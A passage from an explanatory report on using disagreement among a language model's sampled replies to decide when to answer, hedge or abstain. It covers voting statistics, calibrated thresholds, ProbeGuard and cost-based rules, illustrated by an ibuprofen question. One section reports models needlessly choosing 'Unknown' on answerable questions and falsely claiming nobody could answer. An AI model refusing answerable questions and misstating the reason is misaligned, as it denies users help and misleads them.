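| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The first three tests are mathematics with open answers, and the other two are multiple choice. Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of ten increases would be 1 in 1,024. The comparisons aren't fully independent, and several of the differences could be noise on their own, so the main evidence is that the index rose every time. The models also got fewer questions wrong with reasoning on, so the averages with and without it cover different questions. Althoubi also ran the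 comparison using only questions with at least two wrong samples in both modes. Nine comparisons had enough data, and the index rose in all nine.

More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but on MATH-500, voting reduced errors by about the same proportion for four reasoning models (25.0%) as for four models without reasoning (24.9%). Accuracy rose by only 1.1 points for the reasoning models, compared with 3.5 points for the others, because the reasoning models had fewer errors to remove.

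Althoubi explains this as two effects that roughly cancel. Reasoning makes errors more alike, which makes them harder to outvote, but it also leaves fewer questions on which the model is usually wrong. With the same weights, reasoning cut the average share of questions that the model got right in fewer than half of its samples from 36.9% to 13.6%. The evidence for this drop is strong because it appeared in all ten comparisons. The evidence that more similar errors are harder to outvote is weaker. When only a minority of samples were right, the right answer still won the vote in 9.8% of cases for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The two effects also came close to canceling exactly only on MATH-500. On the other four tests combined, voting removed 16.3% of the remaining errors for the reasoning models and 9.1% for the others.

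On a yes-or-no question, two wrong samples always give the same answer, so the collision index is always 1. Reasoning can't concentrate the errors any further, but it can still turn a wrong answer that only some samples give into one that they all give. It should help mainly by reducing the number of questions the model usually gets wrong, though none of the five tests used yes-or-no questions.

### How much agreement is worth

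Disagreement is still informative because accuracy usually rises with agreement. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* and looked at roughly the fifth of each model's runs with the highest agreement. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the accuracy of single samples over all runs, and the second is the accuracy of the majority answer in the high-agreement runs.

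| Model | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 39% → 55% | 16% → 59% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49% → 74% | 26% → 74% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason first | 55% → 83% | 38% → 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47% → 59% | 12% → 42% |

Accuracy was 1.2 to 3.6 times as high when agreement was high, but even the best groups were wrong about one time in six. The increase was larger on AIME, which has more possible wrong answers, than on the four-option test. The tests also differ in difficulty, so the number of options may not be the only reason.

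Zhang and colleagues also examined why samples agree when the majority is wrong. They simulated independent samples using the model's usual pattern of answers to each question, which they estimated from its other runs. In new tests of five open models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement. For the GPT-4.1 models, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. Samples can therefore agree on a wrong answer simply because the model favours it, and drawing more samples only measures that preference more precisely. The researchers call agreement "graded evidence" rather than certification because more agreement makes a right answer more likely, but even complete agreement can't guarantee one.

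Other studies also found consistent answers that were wrong. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), each model was more accurate when its answers agreed, but the share of questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all eight presentations ranged from 12.1% to 27.0% across twelve models. In two of the studies described earlier, GPT-5 mini was wrong on 16% of the hypotheses it judged the same way every time, and GPT-5.2 was wrong on 30% of the triage cases it judged consistently.

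Lucky guesses also limit how well any measure of confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. Althoubi considers a model that knows some answers and guesses the rest, where nothing in its output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. If its accuracy is *a* and a guess is right with probability *g*, it knows a fraction *K* = (*a* − *g*)/(1 − *g*) of the answers, and the highest possible AUROC is *K*/*a* + ½(1 − *K*)*g*/*a*. At 75% accuracy, the limit is 0.94 with four options but only 0.83 with two, because more of the right answers are lucky guesses.

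A developer can learn different things from a split vote and a unanimous one. Suppose a model is asked 100 yes-or-no questions nine times each, and the nine answers to each question are counted as a vote. The model is right 95% of the time on 60 of the questions, 5% of the time on 15, and 50% of the time on the other 25. On average, about 47 of the votes are unanimous, and 80% of those are right. About 21 votes split 5–4 or 6–3, and 97% of those are on the 25 questions the model gets right half the time.

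Now suppose the model is right in 95% of samples on only 35 questions and in 5% of samples on 40 others. The expected numbers of unanimous and close votes stay the same, and the close votes still have the same source, but only 47% of the unanimous votes are right. In both cases, a split vote is good evidence that the model would often reverse its answer. Until the developer has checked the model's record on similar questions, a unanimous vote is weak evidence that the answer is true.

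## How can disagreement among samples trigger abstention?

Because a split vote is good evidence that a model would often reverse its answer, software can take a vote before it replies and hold back the verdict if the vote is close. A rule of this kind is called a disagreement gate. For the ibuprofen question, it could work like this:

1. The software checks whether the question calls for a yes or a no, and whether a wrong answer could do harm. If either answer is no, it sends a single reply as usual.
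2. It puts the question to the model 20 times, each time in a new conversation.
3. It records each reply as "yes", "no" or "no verdict".
4. It divides the number of votes for the more common verdict by 20.
5. If this vote share is at least 90%, it sends one of the replies that gave the majority verdict. From 70% up to 90%, it gives the verdict and warns the user that the model's answers conflicted. Below 70%, it abstains and suggests asking a pharmacist.

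With 14 "yes" and 6 "no" replies, "yes" has 70% of the vote, so the user gets a hedged "yes". These thresholds are only examples, and the right ones depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

If 5% of a service's questions go through the gate, the first step reduces the average number of replies generated per question from 20 to 0.95 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95. But the gate offers no protection when the first step misclassifies a dangerous question as harmless.

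### Drawing and counting the replies

The samples should use the same settings as the reply the user would otherwise get. Lowering the temperature makes the replies agree more often without giving the model any new information. If a one-word reply has a 0.70 chance of being "yes" at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance that five samples all agree from 17% to 43%. Keeling and Street recommend the training temperature for measuring what a model has learned, but a gate that predicts what users would see should use the service's temperature.

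Each sample should also reason for as long as the real reply would, and give its verdict last. Samples with little reasoning take less compute, but their verdicts usually vary more, as they did in Suzuki's tests. An abstention rule based on them would therefore withhold some answers that the model gives consistently when it reasons at full length.

Another way to save money is to generate the opening of the reasoning once and let all the samples branch from it. The samples then share any mistake in that opening. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, calculate how much precision this loses. If any two samples have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* samples is only as precise as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.2, 20 samples are as precise as about four independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be only as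 precise as 1/ρ, or five. Extra branches give a more precise estimate of which answers follow from one opening, but a user who asks again gets a new opening.

Some replies will be neither "yes" nor "no". Suppose 12 replies say "yes", one says "no" and seven say that it depends on the user's kidneys. "Yes" has 92% of the verdicts but only 60% of the replies. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) counted a reply with no readable answer as agreeing with nothing, which lowers the vote share. That is the safer rule here, because a flat "yes" would leave out a condition that the model often mentions. Asking the user about kidney disease would be better still. Replies that break off because they ran out of space contain no sign of doubt, so the software can simply generate them again.

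Forcing every reply into a single letter makes the votes easier to count but can change the verdict, as it did in the asthma case. It is safer to let the model answer in its usual format and extract the verdict afterwards.

### Rewording the question

A gate can include a few rewordings of the question, since repeating it verbatim can't show whether the answer depends on the wording. One rewording might be "Is it dangerous to take ibuprofen with lisinopril?" A model that leans towards "yes" whatever the question would answer "yes" to both this and the original, and the two answers would contradict each other. Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question can similarly expose a bias towards a particular letter.

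A rewording must not change the facts in the prompt. Sethi compared a model's first answer with its answers to three rewordings, all at temperature zero. The careful version of the test changed only the instructions around the question, while the careless version also replaced words with synonyms, padded the prompt and deleted recent history. A changed answer in the careless version could therefore mean that the model had lost information it needed. Three rewordings also give a coarse score, because the share of answers that match the first can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

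Sethi's system replaced an answer when fewer than half of the rewordings reproduced it. In a test with a small model, the agreement score separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.990, but the system used 4.32 times as many calls as taking a single sample and every outcome was the same. Detecting an error doesn't help if the replacement is also wrong. Abstaining requires no replacement, so the score may still be useful for deciding when to withhold an answer.

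A more demanding check is to have the model answer by two different methods. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) compares an answer reasoned out in words with one computed by a program the model writes, and treats a match as very strong evidence that the answer is correct. This check suits a dose calculation better than a question about whether two drugs are safe together.

### How many samples are enough?

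If a model answers "yes" with probability *p* and "no" otherwise, the chance that all *n* samples agree is *p*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 0.8, five samples all agree about 33% of the time. An assistant that abstains only when its samples disagree would therefore still answer about a third of such questions.

The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from a unanimous vote. If a fraction *d* of replies disagree with a given verdict, the chance that *n* samples all agree with it is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *d* gives a 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

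| Samples | All agree when *p* = 0.8 | All agree when *p* = 0.9 | Upper bound on dissent after no dissent: 3/*n* | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 30% | 26% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 12% | 15% | 14% |
| 60 | under 0.001% | 0.2% | 5% | 4.9% |

The bound assumes that the software chose the verdict before drawing the samples, such as by taking it from an earlier reply. If the software instead accepts whichever verdict the samples agree on, five matching samples are even weaker evidence, because a model equally likely to say yes or no still gives five matching replies 6% of the time.

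If every sample must agree, taking more samples makes the gate withhold too many stable answers. At *p* = 0.98, a user would rarely see a reversal, but 20 samples contain at least one dissent 33% of the time, and 60 samples do so 70% of the time. A larger sample should therefore tolerate some dissent. If the gate answers when at least 18 of 20 replies agree, it withholds answers to fewer than 1% of questions with *p* = 0.98, but it still answers 21% of those with *p* = 0.8. Applying the same 90% threshold to 60 samples, so that at least 54 must agree, reduces the 21% to about 3%.

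How often disagreement would trigger abstention depends on the system and the questions. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes an AI agent that decides how urgently staff should act on readings from patients at home. The agent reached the same result in all five runs on 83% of repeated evaluations, so a rule requiring all five runs to agree would have withheld about one result in six.

### Stopping early

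Many questions don't need the full number of samples. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, drew replies one at a time and stopped once the leading answer was likely to stay in the lead. Their rule first treats every possible vote share as equally likely. After *v*₁ votes for the leader and *v*₂ for the runner-up, the leader's true share of the votes between those two follows a Beta(*v*₁ + 1, *v*₂ + 1) distribution. Sampling stops when at least 95% of that distribution lies above one half. The rule needed 3.3 times fewer samples on average than drawing a fixed number, which was 40 on most tasks, and lost less than 0.1 points of accuracy.

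*CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) also used the model's confidence in each reply. Its method reduced the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7, with accuracy within 0.4 points of a full vote.

Both methods identify the most common answer, which is easier than checking that the model rarely gives any other. On a yes-or-no question, the Beta rule stops sampling when the answers are split 4–0, 6–1 or 8–2. If a model gives its more common answer with probability *p* = 0.8, its first four replies will match 41% of the time, so a gate that used this rule would often stop sampling before the model gave a different answer.

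A gate can stop sampling once the remaining replies can no longer change the outcome. If it needs 18 matching replies out of 20, it can withhold the yes-or-no answer as soon as both "yes" and "no" have three votes. That takes about eight replies on average when the model is evenly split. A perfectly consistent model still needs 18 replies, so stopping early saves the most replies on questions where the gate withholds the answer.

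Stopping sooner on consistent questions requires more care, because a test that is reliable when checked once has many chances to fail when checked after every reply. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe describe a test that works like a bet and stays valid however often the software checks it. The software picks a verdict from a trial reply and starts with a stake of 1. For each new reply, it multiplies the stake by, for example, 1.5 if the reply matches the verdict and 0.5 if it doesn't. If the true share of matching replies is 50% or less, the stake doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Eight matching replies in a row are enough to bring the stake above 20.

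That shows only that the verdict has a majority. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a test for whether an answer's share exceeds a chosen level. To test for 80%, the software could multiply the stake by 1.2 for each match and by 0.2 for each mismatch. If the true share is exactly 80%, the stake stays the same on average, since 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1. The stake reaches 20 after 17 matching replies, or after 26 matching replies and one mismatch. A model that consistently gives the same wrong answer will also pass quickly.

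### Thresholds with an error guarantee

A threshold of 90% agreement limits how often the model would reverse the answers it gives, but not how many of them are wrong. To limit errors, a developer has to test the threshold on calibration questions, which have known answers and resemble the ones users will ask.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, took a greedy reply, drew ten more at temperature 0.9, and counted how many of the ten matched it. The system answers if the number of matches reaches a threshold λ. To choose λ, they used conformal risk control, a statistical method that picks the lowest threshold at which

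(*W*(λ) + 1) / (*m* + 1) ≤ α

where *m* is the number of calibration questions, *W*(λ) is the number of them that the system would answer wrongly at that threshold, and α is the highest acceptable error rate. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the system gets the next question wrong. With 199 calibration questions and α at 5%, the system may give at most nine wrong answers, because (9 + 1)/200 = 0.05.

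This guarantee covers wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answered 90 of the 199 questions and got nine wrong, its error rate among the questions it answered, called selective risk, would be 10%. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration questions, so a developer with an unlucky set could exceed the limit.

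Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method on Gemini Pro, an early Google model. One test used questions about people's schedules, with α at 10% and 3,200 calibration questions. In one version, the model was asked how many of the ten extra replies matched the first. That version abstained on 11.7% of questions and answered 8.2% wrongly. A version that used the probability of the reply's text answered 8.4% wrongly but abstained on 21.9%. On trivia questions with short answers, the two versions did about equally well, so counting matches may have less of an advantage when the whole reply is "yes" or "no".

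A method called Learn-then-Test can limit the selective risk itself. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each possible threshold as a hypothesis to reject, namely that the error rate among answered questions exceeds α. Suppose α is 10% and a gate that requires ten matching replies answers 200 calibration questions, of which it gets 10 wrong. If its true error rate were 10%, the chance of seeing 10 or fewer errors would be

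P[Bin(200, 0.10) ≤ 10] ≈ 0.008

where Bin(200, 0.10) is the number of errors in 200 answers when each is wrong with probability 0.10. Since 0.008 is below 0.05, the developer can accept this threshold with 95% confidence. The gate would have passed with up to 12 errors, but not with 13.

A developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the best one is more likely to find one that passes by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 limit by the number of thresholds. With five thresholds, the limit is 0.01 and this one still passes, but with 20 the limit is 0.0025 and it fails. Alternatively, the developer can fix an order in advance, usually from the strictest threshold to the loosest, test each at the full 0.05, and stop at the first failure.

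Strict limits on the error rate require many calibration questions. To establish an error rate below 5%, the gate must let through answers to at least 59 of these questions, all of them correct. The same arithmetic requires about 60 samples to establish that dissent is below 5%.

Both methods assume that users' questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. A gate calibrated on exam questions may make more errors on questions from worried patients, and an update to the model can invalidate the threshold. The methods also require a known right answer. For the appeals that divided the judges, a developer could guarantee that the model rarely reverses itself but would have trouble defining what counts as an error.

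### ProbeGuard and the unanimous errors

When every vote is unanimous, no threshold on the vote can separate right answers from wrong ones. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) presents ProbeGuard, a system that checks for other signs of error in unanimous answers to medical questions. The researchers added it to an existing system that samples eight replies at temperature 0.7. If the replies disagree, the existing system searches medical texts and asks again until they agree, for up to eight rounds.

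On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, the model Qwen3-8B gave eight matching answers in the first round on 746 questions, 59% of the total. It was wrong on 100 of those 746, or 13.4%. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, 79.0% of its unanimous answers were wrong.

The first-round vote share still helped separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.677. The final vote share scored 0.512, barely above chance, and when the replies did not agree until the fourth round, they were wrong 58.2% of the time. The later prompts showed the model its earlier answers and told it to reduce disagreement, so a rule for when to abstain should count the votes before those prompts.

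When the votes are unanimous, ProbeGuard first checks whether the reasons agree. The idea is that a model with real knowledge will cite the same mechanism each time, while one with a misconception will make up a different justification for each reply. The software uses a fixed list of cue words, such as "therefore" and "most likely", to extract the concluding sentences from each of the eight explanations. For each of the 28 pairs of explanations, a second, smaller model estimates the probability that the first conclusion implies the second, and the reverse. The software keeps the lower probability from each pair and averages them. On MedQA, this score had an AUROC of 0.587, only slightly better than chance. This is unsurprising, since a widespread misconception can come with a standard explanation.

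ProbeGuard also tests whether the model keeps a unanimous answer when shown evidence against it. It has the model write two to four search queries for such evidence, retrieves up to eight documents, and asks the question eight more times with those documents in the prompt. It instructs the model to weigh the challenge seriously but to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it. The keep rate is the share of these eight replies that keep the original answer.

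In one case, a patient who had spent a week in hospital after a stroke developed pneumonia. All eight replies named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia outside hospital. The search for counter-evidence found documents on hospital-acquired infections, and all eight new replies gave the correct answer, *Staphylococcus aureus*. The original question mentioned the hospital stay, but the first eight explanations didn't address it.

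| What the model received on the second attempt | Wrong verdicts that flipped | Right verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-evidence and an instruction to challenge the answer | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| The instruction alone | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The instruction and irrelevant documents | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Counter-evidence and a neutral instruction | 12.0% | 3.6% |

The other three rows are controls, and they indicate that the content of the documents caused most of the flips. Most flips were from right to wrong because there were far more right verdicts than wrong ones. On MedQA, about 27 of the 646 right verdicts flipped, as did 14 of the 100 wrong ones. A flip is therefore a reason to doubt a verdict, but not enough to reverse it. The challenge also did not change the other 86 wrong verdicts. The keep rate had an AUROC of 0.642, or 0.685 when combined with the check on the reasons.

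The researchers then used Learn-then-Test to set a threshold on the combined score, limiting selective risk (the error rate among answered questions) to 15%. On average across 50 random splits of the data into calibration and test halves, the system answered 55.3% of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong.

Answering every unanimous question would have produced an error rate of 13.4%, already below the 15% limit. The system withheld answers to nearly half of the questions partly because about 370 calibration questions were too few to confirm that the rate was below the limit. With 875 calibration questions, it could answer 89.2% under the same limit. It could also meet a 10% limit for the first time, but only by restricting its answers to 21.9% of the unanimous questions, with an observed error rate of 6.5%.

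ProbeGuard withheld roughly four right answers for every wrong one. Of all the unanimous answers, 13.4% were wrong, compared with 9.0% of the ones it gave, which implies that about 19% of the ones it withheld were wrong.

The results also show why calibration questions must resemble real ones. When the researchers pooled the calibration questions from two medical exams, no threshold passed, because the model's unanimous answers were wrong more often on one exam than on the other. Within MedQA, the system incorrectly answered 19.1% of the emergency medicine questions it attempted, above the 15% limit that held for the exam as a whole. An emergency department therefore could not rely on the overall guarantee.

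The challenge added a median of 114 seconds per question to the 72 seconds the system already needed to answer. Wang, Wang and Yang tested only three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, and only on multiple-choice questions. A stronger model might write better searches for counter-evidence, but its remaining wrong answers might also be harder to change.

### Cheaper checks

Instead of taking many samples, a system can compare just two answers. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave small models four-option questions, then asked each question again with "I don't know" as a fifth option. The system kept the answer if the model chose it both times and abstained otherwise.

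Across four models and four sets of questions, the share of questions answered wrongly fell from 40.25% to 20.12%. The system also withheld right answers on 9.3% of the questions, roughly one for every two wrong answers it withheld. That ratio is much better than ProbeGuard's, but it is also easier to achieve because these models were wrong so often. The benefit shrank as accuracy rose, and it disappeared for Qwen on a common-sense test where it was already about 85% accurate.

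The models rarely chose "I don't know". On one test, Qwen switched from a wrong answer to "I don't know" on two questions and to another option on 21. The check therefore works mainly by detecting unstable answers. The researchers did not compare it with repeating the original question, so it is unclear how much the extra option helps. The check may also work less well on yes-or-no questions, where the model has no second wrong answer to switch to.

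The check that takes the least compute uses the probabilities the model has already computed for its reply, so it needs no second run. It is usually weaker than resampling. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) compares how well the two methods predict when a majority vote will be wrong. It uses PR-AUC, a score that is higher when a method finds more of the errors with fewer false alarms. Uncertainty in a single reply scored about 0.42, and agreement among replies scored about 0.78. Combining them did better than agreement alone in all three set-ups tested.

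Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*. They had Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, conduct simulated consultations for 551 acute cases, taking a history, ordering tests and giving a diagnosis in each. It was right in 84% of cases. When the researchers accepted the half of the diagnoses with the highest token probability, 89.82% of those were right. When they ran each consultation five times and accepted the half in which the runs agreed most, 98.91% were right.

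They also found a way to get the same 98.91% from a single consultation. The software shows the model only the findings, without the diagnosis or reasoning, and asks it to rate how sufficient they are for a diagnosis on a five-level scale. It then computes a score from the probabilities the model assigns to the five levels. The check added less than 0.3% to consultation time. To reach 95% accuracy among accepted cases, the hospital would need 1.34 consultations per correctly accepted case with this check and 6.84 with five-run consistency.

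But the model may interpret even sufficient evidence differently from one run to the next. On a separate set of 599 patients with abdominal pain, 96.67% of the accepted diagnoses were right with the single-run check and 99.00% with five runs. One patient had gallstones and an inflamed gall bladder. The first run missed the inflammation, while the other four diagnosed it from the same ultrasound findings. The first run had scored high on the evidence check, so only resampling could have revealed the problem.

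In other cases, neither check was good enough. When the researchers removed imaging results from the records of liver cancer patients, the accuracy of accepted diagnoses fell to 84.62%, and several errors recurred when the model ran again. Qiu and colleagues therefore propose trying the check that needs less computing first. Before deployment, a hospital tests the single-run check on its own cases. If the hospital can't confirm at least 95% accuracy, it tests five-run consistency. If that also fails, it sends every case to a clinician. On the abdominal cases, this procedure used an average of 4.54 consultations' worth of computing per case, compared with 1.30 on the original acute cases.

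| Check | Extra computing | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Almost none | Almost none |
| Rating the evidence | One short reading of the findings | Under 0.3% of a consultation |
| Adding "I don't know" | One more run | Little if both runs happen at once |
| Five-run consistency | Four more runs | Little if all five happen at once, otherwise four more runs' time |
| ProbeGuard's challenge | One call to write queries, a search and eight more replies | A median of 114 seconds |

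A large provider can draw 20 independent samples at the same time, in little more than the time the slowest one takes. Stopping early uses less computing but takes longer, because the software has to wait for each reply and check it before drawing another. Drawing the samples in batches of five would be a reasonable compromise. A hospital that runs a model on its own hardware may be able to generate only one reply at a time, in which case five samples take five times as long as one.

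The extra computation is harder to avoid. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) reports that self-consistency used about 19,000 tokens per patient note in a clinical prediction task, compared with 1,900 for a single run, and barely improved the predictions. That is a poor result if the goal is better answers. A gate uses the same samples to decide which answers to withhold, so the extra computation is worthwhile only if the system acts on the disagreement it finds.

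## Answer, hedge or abstain: which serves the user best?

When a disagreement gate finds a split vote, it can give the user the majority verdict, give it with a warning, or withhold it. The best choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do and on what the user would do without an answer.

### When a verdict is worth the risk

Suppose any wrong answer costs the user *e*, an abstention costs *a*, and a right answer costs nothing. If the verdict is wrong with probability *w*, giving it costs *w* × *e* on average. The assistant should therefore answer only if that is less than *a*, which means

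*w* < *a*/*e*

If an error is five times as bad as an abstention, *a*/*e* is 0.2, so the assistant should answer only when its verdict is more than 80% likely to be right. Researchers call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by Chow. For two possible answers, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) expresses the rule as a band from *a*/*e* to 1 − *a*/*e*, and the assistant should abstain if the probability of "yes" falls within it. The band vanishes if an abstention is more than half as bad as an error, because the more likely of two answers is wrong at most half the time.

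If a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with lisinopril, a wrong "yes" could damage their kidneys, while a wrong "no" leaves them with a headache or sends them to a different painkiller. Suppose the harm is 100 for a wrong "yes", 5 for a wrong "no", and 2 for abstaining, because the user then has to ask a pharmacist. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter. Let *s* be the probability that the combination is safe for this user.

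- Answering "yes" costs 100(1 − *s*) on average, which is less than 2 when *s* is above 0.98.
- Answering "no" costs 5*s* on average, which is less than 2 when *s* is below 0.40.

Abstaining has the lowest expected loss when the probability that the combination is safe is between 0.40 and 0.98. This range is lopsided because one error is worse than the other. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) makes the same point about Chow's rule. The table applies these losses to votes of ten samples, treating the share of "yes" votes as the probability that the combination is safe.

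| Votes for "yes" and "no" | Cost of "yes" | Cost of "no" | Cost of abstaining | Cheapest choice | Rule requiring 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–1 | 10 | 4.5 | 2 | Abstain | "Yes" |
| 7–3 | 30 | 3.5 | 2 | Abstain | Abstain |
| 3–7 | 70 | 1.5 | 2 | "No" | Abstain |
| 1–9 | 90 | 0.5 | 2 | "No" | "No" |

A symmetric rule that answers whenever at least 80% of the samples agree gets two of these four votes wrong. It answers "yes" on the 9–1 vote, which is five times as bad as abstaining, and abstains on the 7–3 vote for "no", when answering would have been better.

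### If vote shares are not probabilities

All of this assumes that when nine samples in ten are "yes", the combination is safe nine times in ten. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) cautions that Chow's rule is optimal only for someone who knows the true probabilities exactly, which nobody does in practice. With an assistant, the share of "yes" samples can be far from the true probability that the combination is safe, because it measures only how often the model gives that answer.

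A developer can fix this by replacing each vote share with the fraction of combinations that proved safe when past votes split the same way. If half of the combinations with a 7–3 vote for "no" were safe, *s* is 0.5 instead of 0.3, a "no" has an expected loss of 2.5, and the gate should abstain. If 95% of the combinations with a unanimous "yes" were safe, a "yes" has an expected loss of 5, so the gate should withhold even a unanimous verdict. Unanimous exam answers in the ProbeGuard study were wrong 13.4% of the time, and a "yes" that was wrong that often would have an expected loss of 13.4.

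For each vote, the developer only needs to know which side of a threshold the probability falls on. The lower threshold is fairly easy to check. The upper one is harder, because to be 95% confident that *s* is above 0.98, the developer would need at least 149 past combinations that got the same vote and were all safe. Without that record, a cautious gate would never give a plain "yes" to this kind of question and would withhold many correct answers.

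### How many right answers does abstaining lose?

Yona and colleagues simulated this loss in a 2026 paper. They created 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, and gave each a confidence score. The scores were almost perfectly calibrated, but those of right and wrong answers overlapped, with an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding the least confident answers until only 5% of all the questions got a wrong answer meant discarding 52% of the right answers.

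Out of every 100 questions, the simulated model starts with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. After the cut, it gives 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and withholds 39 right and 20 wrong. It abstains 59 times to avoid 20 errors, so this is better than answering everything only if an error is at least about three times as bad as an abstention. The 5% is a share of all the questions, so the error rate among the 41 answers it still gives is higher, about 12%.

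At an AUROC of 0.85, the same cut discards about 28% of the right answers, and at 0.95 or above it discards less than 5%. In the published results that Yona and colleagues reviewed, confidence scores on realistic factual questions mostly had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 pairings of model and task. Many of those models are old, and a model that started with fewer errors would have to discard fewer right answers to reach a 5% error rate. Still, the loss is large enough that a developer should measure it before choosing a threshold.

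### Offering "unknown" as an answer

If a model is told it can answer "unknown", it may do so even when the question has a definite answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, using 1,000 true-or-false logic questions, all with definite answers. The latest version of their paper tests DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points.

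The researchers then removed the option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models were denying an ability they had, which is only partly convincing. Accuracy across all the questions was about 79% without the extra option, which implies roughly 86% on the questions where the models didn't abstain. So they tended to abstain on the questions they found harder, and if an error is five times as bad as an abstention, 66% accuracy is too low to justify answering.

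Other results suggest that these abstentions had little to do with weighing such risks. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, such as "Cerulean", the models chose that word nearly as often. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". When asked why they had abstained, the models in at least 94.6% of cases chose the explanation that nobody could answer the question over the explanation that they themselves couldn't. The chosen explanation was false, and a user who believed it might stop looking for an answer that exists.

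The abstentions were stable, so resampling wouldn't expose the problem. When the researchers drew three more replies to each of these questions, the models abstained all three times on 66.1% of them. The effect was weaker in larger models. Adding "Unknown" to four-option questions made little difference, which fits *Second Guess*, where models rarely chose "I don't know" as a fifth option.

For yes-or-no questions, it seems safer to leave "unknown" out of the prompt. The model can still flag a question as unclear or missing a necessary fact, and the software can count the verdicts to determine whether to abstain.

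### The case for hedging

Hedging avoids some of this loss. Yona and colleagues consider a set of answers to which a calibrated model assigns 60% confidence. If the model abstains on all of them, it avoids 40 errors in every hundred answers but withholds 60 correct ones. If it hedges, the user gets all hundred, each marked as something to check.

Hedging also lets users weigh the risk for themselves. Suppose the combination is safe with probability 0.95. If a wrong "yes" would do someone 100 units of harm, taking the tablet does 5 units of harm on average, so they are better off asking a pharmacist if the inconvenience is equivalent to 2 units. For a healthier person who would suffer 20 units of harm, the average is only 1, so taking the tablet is better. An assistant that doesn't know which of them is asking can't give both the right verdict, but a good hedge could help each to choose.

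The argument is weaker for yes-or-no questions than for the questions Yona and colleagues had in mind, such as which television station first showed a certain series. A guess at the station that is 60% likely to be right is useful because it narrows hundreds of possibilities to one the user can look up. Someone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe already knows that the answer is "yes" or "no", so "probably yes" at 60% adds little, and the useful part of the reply is the reason for the doubt.

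A commercial objection is that users prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues respond that a model can flag a specific uncertain claim without cluttering the whole reply. Some evidence also suggests that people want to be told about uncertainty when the stakes are high. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI. 79% rated it important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health advice, compared with 77% for legal advice and 42% for role-play and games. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an earlier study in which well-judged expressions of uncertainty increased trust, satisfaction and performance.

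### What people do with a hedge

People who want to know when an assistant is unsure may still take little notice when it tells them. In the main experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 US adults each saw a screenshot of one chatbot reply, either right or wrong, about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure medicine. Many of the replies included a label, percentage or phrase indicating high or low confidence. Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence replies at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence replies at 3.62. They had nothing at stake and only rated a screenshot, so the effect might be larger for people who have to act on the advice.

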